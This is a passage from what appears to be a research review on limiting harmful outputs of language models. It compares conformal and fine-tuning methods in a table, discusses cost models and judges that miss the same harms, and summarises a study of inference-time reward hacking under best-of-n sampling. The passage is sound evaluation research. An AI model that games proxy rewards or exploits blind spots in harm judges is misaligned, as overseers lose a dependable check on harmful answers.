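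| Conformal tail-risk control | Fixed threshold | The simulated human ratings used in calibration, on new prompts | Missed by the machine score, never by the ratings |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | None, apart from a penalty for leaving the reference | Training reward or cost model, and a separate judge | Possible, but not reported separately |
| Conformal policy control | Fixed tolerance, met by staying near a reference | The same exact test used in calibration | None |

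A separate judge is better than none, but two models can miss the same harms, especially if both were trained on similar text. To find harms that the cost model missed, researchers would have to look for answers that it accepted but the judge rated seriously harmful. Neither Chittepu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a count of such answers. The conformal experiment comes closer to testing for missed harms because its machine score is wrong in a known way, but it gives the method correct ratings to correct the error.

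*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does build in an error that the system can't detect, though in the reward rather than in a cost. Its reference is a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. An established reward model serves as the true reward, and the proxy is a smaller model trained on its preferences and deliberately distorted at the highest scores. Where reward hacking appears, best-of-n sampling improves the true reward up to some n and reduces it beyond that. Best-of-n always obeys a ratio cap of n, so this is direct evidence that a policy can get worse while staying within its cap. A softer selection rule reaches the peak without the decline if the developer sets its strength correctly. But these results concern average reward, which a disaster in one answer out of 100,000 would hardly affect. No published experiment seems to have tested a tail-risk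 limit with a cost model known to miss certain harms and then counted the harms that got through.
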